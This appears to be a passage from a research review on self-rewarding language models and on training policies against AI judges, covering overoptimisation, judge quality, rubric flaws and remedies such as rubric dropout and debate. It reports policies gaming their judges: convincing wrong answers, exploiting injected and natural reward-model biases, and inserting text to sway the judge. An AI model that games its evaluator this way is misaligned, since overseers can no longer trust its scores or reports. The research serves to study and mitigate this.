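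For Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap on GSM8K fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of training, at about the same rate for all sizes. The models' answers also became less varied. After training, the models were more likely to produce at least one right answer in a few attempts at a question, but less likely to in a large number of attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and so learned not to give them. Part of the first round's gain came from the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learning to put their answers in the required format, not from better mathematics.

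### A judge no larger than the policy

In experiments at Google, Lee and colleagues had people rate policies trained with a small judge. The judge and the policy were both versions of PaLM 2 XS.

| Task and source of reward | Win rate over SFT | Adjusted for length | Judge and starting policy identical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, reward model | 68% | 59% | No |
| Summaries, direct scoring | 74% | 65% | No |
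| Helpful dialogue, direct scoring | 66% | Not reported | Yes |

Only the helpful-dialogue result is strict self-improvement, because for summaries the policy had been fine-tuned on the task but the judge had not. The helpful-dialogue result was not adjusted for length, but this is less of a concern because the adjustment lowered the other helpful-dialogue results by only 2 or 3 points.

This judge helped even though it agreed with people on summaries only 62.7% of the time. The reward model trained on its labels matched 66.4% of held-out human choices. The two figures come from different samples, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the idea that training on many noisy labels averages out some of the noise. Direct scoring did better still, with raters preferring its summaries to those from the reward-model policy 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. Lee and colleagues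 attribute this to not relying on an outdated reward model. Another possible reason is that a judge scoring answers one at a time can't favour one for coming first or second.

These experiments involved one round of training and one small model. They also lacked a control run with shuffled labels or scores.

### Self-rewarding language models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tested whether a model could repeat the process and become a better judge along the way. The team, from Meta and New York University, started with the base version of Llama 2 70B. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to assess an answer. An earlier version of the model had written the assessments, and the team kept those that ranked answers as people had. This produced the first model, $M_1$. Each round then had five steps:

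1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer out of 5, adding points for qualities such as relevance, coverage and clarity. It does this three times, and the researchers average the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the result becomes the judge and policy for the next round.

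The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. The paper describes $M_1$ to $M_3$ as three iterations, but only $M_2$ and $M_3$ were trained using the model's own scores.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M_1$ | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| $M_2$ | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| $M_3$ | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, without its later correction for length. In separate comparisons on 256 prompts, GPT-4 preferred $M_2$ to $M_1$ 55.5% of the time and $M_1$ to $M_2$ 11.7% of the time, and the rest were ties. It preferred $M_3$ to $M_2$ 47.7% of the time and $M_2$ to $M_3$ 12.5% of the time.

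The researchers also rated answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them. Each successive model had a larger lead over the SFT baseline. With so few prompts, a win rate has a margin of error of up to 14 points, and the raters never compared $M_3$ directly with $M_2$.

Answers more than doubled in length between $M_1$ and $M_3$, so we can't tell from these results how much of the gain came from quality. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and call their results preliminary. They ran the method in one setting and did not study reward hacking or evaluate safety. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were small, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% between $M_1$ and $M_3$.

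In each round, the policy's starting checkpoint also served as the judge, as strict self-improvement requires. Training still relied on two other models, though neither generated any of the answers used for training. Llama 2-Chat generated the prompts, and Claude 2 compared checkpoints to determine when training should stop.

### Do the gains repeat, and when do they stop?

Outside researchers had to rebuild the method. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports doing so for Mistral 7B because there was no open code or dataset. The attempts below are therefore conceptual replications, and each uses self-rewarding as the baseline that a new method is meant to beat. Researchers may have put less effort into tuning this baseline than their own method.

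The most favourable attempt is *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by another team that included Meta researchers. It starts with Llama 3 8B Instruct and adds a rule to stop answers from getting longer. The rule chooses the shortest of the answers scoring close to the best as the preferred one, and the longest of those scoring close to the worst as the rejected one. With this rule, ordinary self-rewarding raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.5% to 35.5% over four rounds. Average length rose only from 1,943 to 2,005 characters, so longer answers can't explain the gain.

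The team added a step that trains the judge. The model compares pairs of its own written judgements and is then trained with DPO to produce the kind it prefers. This raised the win rate to 39.4%. But after one round of judge training, the model preferred whichever judgement gave the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%. The judge's average score also rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. The team trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

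The baseline model hardly improved as a judge. On 170 pairs of answers, it agreed with GPT-4 51.5% of the time before the first round and 53.0% after the fourth, close to guessing. Training used easier comparisons, because the model scored each of seven answers up to 11 times and paired the best with the worst. By the fourth round, GPT-4 agreed with the model on 64% of pairs chosen this way. A model that judges ordinary pairs poorly can apparently still tell its best answers from its worst often enough to be useful for training.

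Wang, He and colleagues (2024) got much worse results in *CREAM* with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models of about 7 billion parameters. A prompted judge made their models worse from the first round, so they mostly replaced it with the reward implied by DPO, which is how much more probable an answer has become since training began. They measured accuracy on five sets of science, common-sense and mathematics questions instead of asking a model to rate chat answers.

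Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) went back to a prompted judge and chat benchmarks for a third set of results, in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*. The table shows the results for plain self-rewarding in all the attempts, with the highest value in each row in bold.

| Model and measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, win rate (original study) | 9.9 | 15.4 | **20.4** | – | – |
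| Llama 3 8B, length-controlled win rate | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | **35.5** |
| Llama 3.1 8B, length-controlled win rate | 8.7 | 13.3 | 17.0 | 17.5 | **19.9** |
| Llama 3, accuracy | 80.2 | **81.0** | 80.7 | 79.3 | 75.6 |
| Llama 2, accuracy | **49.4** | 48.0 | 40.1 | – | – |

On chat benchmarks, most of the gain comes by the third round. Llama 3 8B gained only 0.6 points in its fourth round, and its score on the harder Arena-Hard questions fell slightly. Llama 3.1 8B also peaked on Arena-Hard in round three. In the accuracy tests, Llama 3 improved for one round and then declined, falling to 68.6% in a fifth round.

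The conflict probably comes more from what the researchers measured than from the models. In the study with Llama 3.1 8B, too, four rounds raised GSM8K accuracy only from 53.0% to 55.0%, while the chat win rate more than doubled. Self-rewarding seems to change how a model presents what it knows far more than what it gets right. The *CREAM* models, unlike the others, also appear not to have been trained to judge.

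The weak judge was clearly part of the problem in *CREAM*. When the researchers used an external reward model, helped by the correct answers, Llama 2's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 59.4%, so the policy could learn from better feedback than its own. Successive versions of the self-rewarding Llama 3 model put two answers in the same order only 39% of the time after the first round and 46% after the second, below the 50% expected from unrelated rankings.

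Wang and colleagues at North Carolina used disagreement between the current and previous versions of a model to correct its training. They set the soft label in the DPO loss to the share of answer pairs that both versions rank the same way. When the versions often disagree, training barely separates the answers in each pair. With this change, Llama 3's accuracy rose through the third round, to 83.7%, and was still 82.7% after the fifth.

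Length explains some of the gains on chat benchmarks, and how much depends on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, answers grew by 42% over four rounds. The raw win rate rose by 13.7 points and the length-controlled one by 11.2, so most of the gain survived. The researchers also ran the method on other models and reported each one's best round:

| Model | Length-controlled win rate, before | After self-rewarding |
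|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.7% | 25.5% |

These figures are slightly too high because they come from the round that scored best on the test itself. But the lack of progress at 3 billion parameters and the larger gains at 8 and 70 billion match what Song and colleagues found on mathematics. The gains at 8 billion are also evidence against Zhang's suggestion, based on the repetitive output of one Llama 3 8B model, that models of that size may be unable to improve themselves. However, the training was not fully independent of stronger models, because GPT-4o helped select the examples that taught these models to judge.

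Wang and colleagues at Peking University also suggest that progress slows because the model's worst answers improve along with its best ones, leaving DPO less contrast to learn from. Over four rounds, the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o mini, shrank to a ninth of its original size. To widen it, they take rejected answers from the original model when those score lower, and preferred answers from a trial version trained one step ahead when those score higher. Two rounds of this raised Llama 3.1 8B to 27.9%, using about as much computing power as four ordinary rounds. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the raw win rate rose from 2.9% to 8.2% but the length-controlled rate reached only 3.4%, so nearly all of that gain came from longer answers.

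### A theory of why repetition helps

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated rounds can overcome a poor starting model, under certain assumptions. Their reward is simpler than a prompted judge. It is the log-probability that the model itself gives to an answer, $r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$. Putting this into the formula for the ideal policy, with the current model as the reference, gives

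$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the model becomes more certain of the answer it already preferred. If it starts by giving two possible answers probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, the first rises to 0.69 after one round, 0.84 after two and 0.96 after three.

The theory measures the model's initial uncertainty by

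$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*_0(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y^*_0(x)$ is the starting model's most probable answer. If that answer always has probability 0.01, $\kappa_0$ is 100. Long answers make it enormous. With a probability of 0.9 for each of 100 tokens, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003 and $\kappa_0$ is about 38,000.

A single round fails on a prompt if the new model gives its most likely answer a probability of at most one half. In the worst case, the failure rate is at least on the order of $\sqrt{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|/n}$, where $\kappa_0$ is larger when the starting model is more uncertain, $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce, and $n$ is the number of training samples. An uncertain model therefore may not settle on an answer in one round. Over repeated rounds, the starting model's influence shrinks exponentially, and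 the remaining error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The proof assumes that the set of possible models includes the ideal policy. It also assumes that, for every prompt and in every round, the favourite answer has at least some fixed probability and a clear lead over the runner-up. Because these conditions must hold throughout training, they rule out by assumption some of the ways training could break down.

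The proof defines the "optimal" answer as the model's own most probable one and success as becoming confident in it, without reference to human preferences. If the correct answer in the example above is the one that starts at 0.40, three rounds reduce its probability to 0.04. This sharpening helps when the model's most probable answer is usually right, and otherwise makes its mistakes more consistent. The result fits the loss of variety that Song and colleagues observed, but it doesn't explain the gains in the original study, where the reward came from written assessments.

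### Wrong answers that convince the judge

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a more pessimistic result. Qwen3-4B answered GSM8K questions and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. DPO then trained it to prefer answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers to the test questions, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Rewarding correct answers instead, with everything else unchanged, produced no such inflation, so the judge's verdicts were the cause.

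Zhou had deliberately kept the policy's accuracy low by making it answer without its usual reasoning. The difference between the acceptance rate and the accuracy $a$ is

$$\text{excess} = (1-a)F - aM \le 1-a,$$

where $F$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $M$ is the share of right ones that it rejects. A policy that is right 20% of the time can therefore look up to 80 points better than it is, while one that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10. When the models reasoned normally and got 76–88% right, the excess was only 9 to 13 points.

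This short training procedure had little power to teach mathematics, since even training on the correct answers raised accuracy by only about 3 points. The flat accuracy is therefore limited evidence against using the model's own judgements. Those judgements were somewhat informative. Before training, the judge accepted 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, so 28% of accepted answers were correct, compared with 21% of all answers. By the definition in *Mind the Gap*, the model had a positive gap of 7 points, but DPO didn't turn it into better answers. A positive gap makes improvement possible but doesn't guarantee that a particular training method will achieve it.

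Other models were also more easily fooled by the trained policy's mistakes:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

This weakens the common safeguard of using another company's model as the evaluator, because that model may make enough of the same mistakes as the judge to show a gain that isn't there. Nearly all the favourable results on self-rewarding use GPT-4 or GPT-4o as the evaluator. But these results are for open-ended chat, where nobody has run an equivalent check against known answers.

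Zhou found significant inflation in only three of the five runs that used Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge.

Requiring the judge, Qwen3-4B, to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's largely solved the problem. It then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute the solution. The judge could solve 93% of these problems on its own, but seeing a finished answer first led it to accept wrong ones. In a further test, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted only an exact match. Using this check as the reward prevented the inflation, but accuracy stayed about the same.

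The remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem itself. On programming tasks, where judges chose the best of 16 solutions, answering first made a judge with 1.7 billion parameters slightly more misleading and a judge with 8 billion considerably less misleading. Most of Zhou's tests of the remedy depend on a final answer that a program can match exactly, which essays and advice don't have.

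## When does training against an AI judge stop improving quality?

Zhou's models learned to convince their judge without getting more answers right. In other experiments, quality rises and then falls as training continues, even though the reward keeps climbing. Researchers call this overoptimisation. How soon it starts and how severe it gets depend heavily on the quality of the judge, but training against even an accurate judge can make answers worse if its rubric leaves out something important.

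### The curve from 2022

To measure the effect, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the smaller models with PPO and tracked the gold reward throughout.

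The gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one, this formula fitted the results well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the small reward model's errors pull it down. (This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty.) The reward peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak is at $d \approx 4.5$, a KL divergence of about 20, and the gold reward there is 1.8 above its starting value. By $d \approx 12$, the gold reward has fallen back to its starting value. With $\beta = 0.3$, the peak is at $d \approx 10$, and the gold reward there is 3.1 above its starting value.

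For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ barely changed with reward model size, while $\beta$ improved smoothly as reward models grew. A larger reward model therefore allowed longer training before quality peaked, and a larger gain. Policy size mattered less, since a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one. Adding a KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

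The fall in gold reward requires errors that training can exploit, or errors that grow as the answers become less like the ones the reward model learned from. Random error alone would not cause it. If the small model's score were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the gold reward would rise by half as much as the score and never decline.

Because a model supplied all the labels, this was in effect an experiment in AI feedback. It measured the gap between a reward model and the judge it learned from. Any difference between that judge and people would add to that gap.

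The formula is less certain than the shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the formula to DPO and similar methods, measuring quality by win rates judged by GPT-4. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but about the same error as a quadratic curve in $d$. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline in quality.

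### How much do more labels help?

Gao and colleagues found that more labels gave better results but could not describe the relationship with a simple rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers, so even perfect use of the labels can only find the best of those. The gain over the starting policy therefore obeys

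$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that training allows and $p$ is the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a new prompt.

If $p = 1$, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data by only 11% and adds about 2.3 to the useful KL divergence. A policy that moves beyond that divergence from its reference gains nothing more from the labels and may start to exploit their gaps.

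Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by training models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The predicted form explained 97–99% of the variation in the gains. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of running reinforcement learning, and they measured success with the same reward model that had supplied the labels. The rule therefore describes the returns from cheaper labelling, but not the damage from a biased judge.

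### The same rise and fall with AI judges

In the creative-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, many policies also peaked and then declined. Those trained with direct-answer judges lost an average of 60 Elo points between their best checkpoint and the end of training, and those trained with reasoning judges lost 130. One policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked at 803 Elo but fell to 501 by step 460, below the policy whose reasoning judge had received no special training.

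With reasoning judges, larger policies peaked sooner. The 8-billion-parameter policy was at its best around step 130, the 4-billion one around step 320, and the smaller ones near the end of training. This does not contradict the 2022 finding on policy size, because Gao and colleagues measured training in KL divergence rather than steps, and a larger policy may move further from its starting point with each step. Raychev and colleagues did not fit a curve in KL divergence because their surviving records of it were not precise enough.

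The clearest evidence on why quality stops rising comes from rubric rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept everything else the same. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in training, checked the answers.

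Every 25 steps, the researchers identified criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They then calculated the share of these new credits, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. This measure is conservative because it excludes credits that only one or two members rejected.

| Measure | Medicine, weak judge | Medicine, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
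|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the whole panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |
| Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric (7-point scale) | −2.26 | −0.95 | −1.65 | −0.31 |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel rejected about two-thirds of the new credits the judge gave the policy. The panel's scores had levelled off while the weak judge's kept rising. With the strong judge, the two sets of scores rose together, and the share of rejected credits showed no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results under the weak judge, with the share of rejected credits starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points.

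Scores on HealthBench, whose criteria were not used in training, showed the same pattern. With the weak judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.316 and was still rising at the end of training.

The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, assumed content that the answer never stated, or accepted a statement that was on topic but didn't make the required point. Each kind accounted for roughly a third of 53,447 cases, and the proportions hardly changed during training. The policy led the judges to make more of these mistakes as training went on, rather than increasingly unusual ones.

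Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the peak without a panel. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In every run, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The weak judge's score couldn't be used to detect the peak because it was still near its maximum at the end.

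### When the rubric is the problem

The final medical policy trained against the strong judge looked better to evaluators only when they had the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare it with the model before reinforcement learning. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the earlier model on 78.4% without it.

Training made answers more complete, by 1.07 points on a 7-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The same models gave both verdicts, so a judge misreading the criteria cannot explain this. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers satisfied rose from 27.6%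 to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Rewarding a policy mainly for inclusion encourages longer answers with more claims, some of them false.

HealthBench has a milder version of the same imbalance, with 76% of its weight on things an answer should include, so its rising score under the strong judge is weaker evidence of better medical answers than it appears.

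The preference for the untrained model also doesn't prove that the trained model's answers are worse, because no doctors compared the two and each set-up had only one training run. But language models usually favour longer answers, so length bias is unlikely to explain their preference for the untrained model's shorter ones. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria against common errors to see whether the preference reverses, but they did not try it.

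Rubrics written by language models can also reward claims that no evidence supports. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to write rubrics for questions that the supplied documents could not answer. Another model then tried to write a high-scoring answer. On 8–26% of 150 questions, depending on which model wrote the rubric, an unsupported answer scored at least as well as an honest one that explained what evidence was missing. Rubrics built from a checked statement of what the evidence allowed had no such failures on the 45 hardest questions.

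These percentages depend heavily on which model verifies honesty and on its settings. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, changing only that model or its settings raised the failure rate from 33% to 76% or 67%. The experiment also used deliberate attacks rather than reinforcement learning, so it shows that the weaknesses exist but not how often training would exploit them.

### Which biases does training find?

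In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which errors a judge makes, so it is hard to say when the policy began to exploit one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by adding a known bias to a judge. Each answer received the judge's normal score, plus a bonus of 0.5 if it had a certain irrelevant feature, such as a particular tone or format. The researchers could then track the normal score and the bonus separately.

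They trained Qwen3-4B with four such biases on two tasks. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus while its normal score levelled off or fell. This hacking began between steps 68 and 478. The policy tended to find a bias sooner when the rewarded feature appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones, because training for quality then made the feature more common too. In the two runs without hacking, the feature may have been too rare for the policy to find by chance.

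Training on health questions with the unmodified judge raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with one of the biases added to the judge lowered it to 36.1. Some of the affected policies scored no worse on Arena-Hard than before training, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the damage.

An automated agent that read the training logs, without access to the separate scores, located the start of hacking to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined the steps one at a time missed three of the six cases. The bonuses were artificial and affected one small policy, so the step counts are of little use for predicting other runs. But the experiment does show that a policy can train for hundreds of steps before it exploits a flaw, so a short run without hacking is poor evidence that a judge is safe to train against for longer.

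Reward models have many naturally occurring biases that training can exploit. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2. All five scored confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones more often than not. When a correct answer included an expression of doubt, their accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. They also favoured answers that agreed with the user or appeared in certain positions, and favoured or penalised the styles of particular language models.

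Trying to remove a reward model's bias can create the opposite bias. An older reward model gave long answers to school mathematics problems higher scores than short ones. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, gave short answers higher scores, sometimes even when the short answer was wrong and the long one was correct.

Fein and colleagues tested a correction that needs no retraining. They computed a reward model's average internal activations on hedged answers and on direct ones, then scaled the difference to length one to get a direction $p$. For each new answer, they replaced the activations $h$ with $h - (p \cdot h)\,p$, which removes the component along $p$. This reduced the biases involving length, uncertainty and position without noticeably lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. It did not work well for sycophancy or model style, which do not seem to lie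 along one direction. The researchers trained no policies, so it is unknown whether the correction would delay overoptimisation.

### Does the judge or the gap set the pace?

In principle, a policy more capable than its judge should find the judge's errors faster. If this effect mattered most, developers would need to keep the judge more capable than the policy, and a fixed judge would become less safe to use with each new generation of models. Alternatively, the judge's own quality may matter most, regardless of which policy is trained against it.

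Wang (2026, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*) tried to separate these explanations on GSM8K, using 12 judge-policy pairs. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The judges came from three model families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge saw a problem and a solution, without the correct answer, and replied only yes or no. The table shows results for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of test problems before training. Judge quality is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one.

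| Judge | Judge quality | Wrong answers accepted, before | After 100–150 steps | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 21% |

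No pair produced a detectable gain in accuracy. The largest average gain at any point in training was 3.7 percentage points, about the size of the sampling error. Training therefore did not follow the 2022 curve, in which quality rises and then falls, because quality never clearly rose.

Wang measured the depth of hacking as the share of wrong answers that the judge would have rejected at first but came to accept. For Qwen2.5 7B this is $(0.47 - 0.16)/(1 - 0.16)$, or about 37%. Across the 12 pairs, better judges had a lower depth of hacking, with a rank correlation of −0.69 and a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each family the larger judge also had a lower depth, but size did not predict it well across families, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 37% to 85%.

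The evidence on how quickly judges are fooled is less clear. In the most informative comparison, the judge with the larger advantage over its policy was fooled 3.5 times sooner, which is evidence against the idea that a larger advantage delays this. But 12 pairs were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well, so the experiment provides little evidence about the most worrying case, a judge less capable than the policy it trains.

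To check whether the recipe could improve a policy at all, Wang repeated it with a reward for correct answers. The larger policy improved by 5.4 points and the smaller one by 2.2, which is within the margin of error. The smaller policy's lack of improvement may therefore have nothing to do with the judges, though its collapse to 2% or 9% under the weakest ones clearly does.

The training logs were misleading too. Accuracy on sampled training answers rose in 11 of the 12 pairs. In the four cases Wang examined, the policy had mostly become more consistent in giving its most common answer, with no detectable change in how often that answer was right. This is the sharpening that Fu and colleagues described in theory.

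These mathematics results probably carry over to dialogue only in part. The link between judge quality and depth probably holds, because the rubric experiments found the same contrast between weak and strong judges on open-ended questions. But training a chat model against a mediocre judge probably does bring some gain. Rewarding a wrong sum teaches nothing useful, whereas quality in conversation comes in degrees, and some of what a mediocre judge rewards, such as clarity, is part of what people want. Human raters did prefer the dialogue policies that Lee and colleagues trained with a small judge. However, a judge can recalculate a sum but has no such check on persuasive bad advice. The mathematics results are therefore a better guide to how errors spread than to when a chat model stops improving.

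### Rewarding a changing part of the rubric

A fixed rubric gives the policy the same target at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried removing a random part of each rubric, chosen anew each time, before calculating the reward. Within a step, all answers to a prompt are still scored on the same criteria, so they can be compared fairly.

Dropping criteria at random might help because it makes the reward less dependable for an answer that exploits one criterion than for one that is better all round. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers keep an average lead of 2. But the first answer's lead is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. Yang and colleagues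 present this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

Their baseline also tests the 2022 curve. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the models on separate benchmarks every 20 steps. For the 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. A constant difference in strictness between the judges could not explain why one score fell while the other rose. The study comes largely from Scale AI and shares an author with the one by Mahmoud and colleagues, so it is not a fully independent replication, but it used a different policy and reference judge.

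The table shows Claude's scores. The last three columns average over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and task | Best score, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
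| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised scores by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science, mostly by slowing the decline, since peak scores were about the same with and without it. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping the ordinary run at its best checkpoint would have given 67.5, ten points more than with dropout. A developer who can run a stronger judge every 20 steps would therefore do better to stop at the peak, and use dropout to limit the loss if they miss it.

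The method adds almost no overhead, since the judge makes the same number of calls. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than keeping them all. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers also gave worse results than leaving the rubric unchanged.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens the effect of randomly dropping criteria. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped whole groups, which improved results further on both tasks at every model size. Each condition had only one run, so some of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

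### Giving the judge a critic

Debate training addresses the judge's errors more directly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker judge, kept fixed during training, read a solution and a critique, then decided whether the final answer was right. If the solver's reward was $r$, the critic received $1 - r$. The trained model was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

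| Training | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Checks against correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between judging alone and checking against correct answers, a modest gain of 2 points. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak and the judge's verdicts tracked correctness less and less. By 60% of the way through training, nearly every solution contained text meant to influence the judge. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. This stability matters more than the 2-point gain because, where no correct answers exist, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked.

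The judge's quality mattered here too. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning and limited it to short responses, the policy learned to fool it faster. Letting the solver reply to the critique raised the weakened judge's accuracy almost to that of the normal judge with one critique, but a reply did not help the normal judge.

In early debate trials without a word limit, critics won almost every time because their long critiques swayed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but also kept critics from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to fool the judge unless something restrains them. They also cite a study with a similar design in which accuracy rose but critics learned to exploit the judge.

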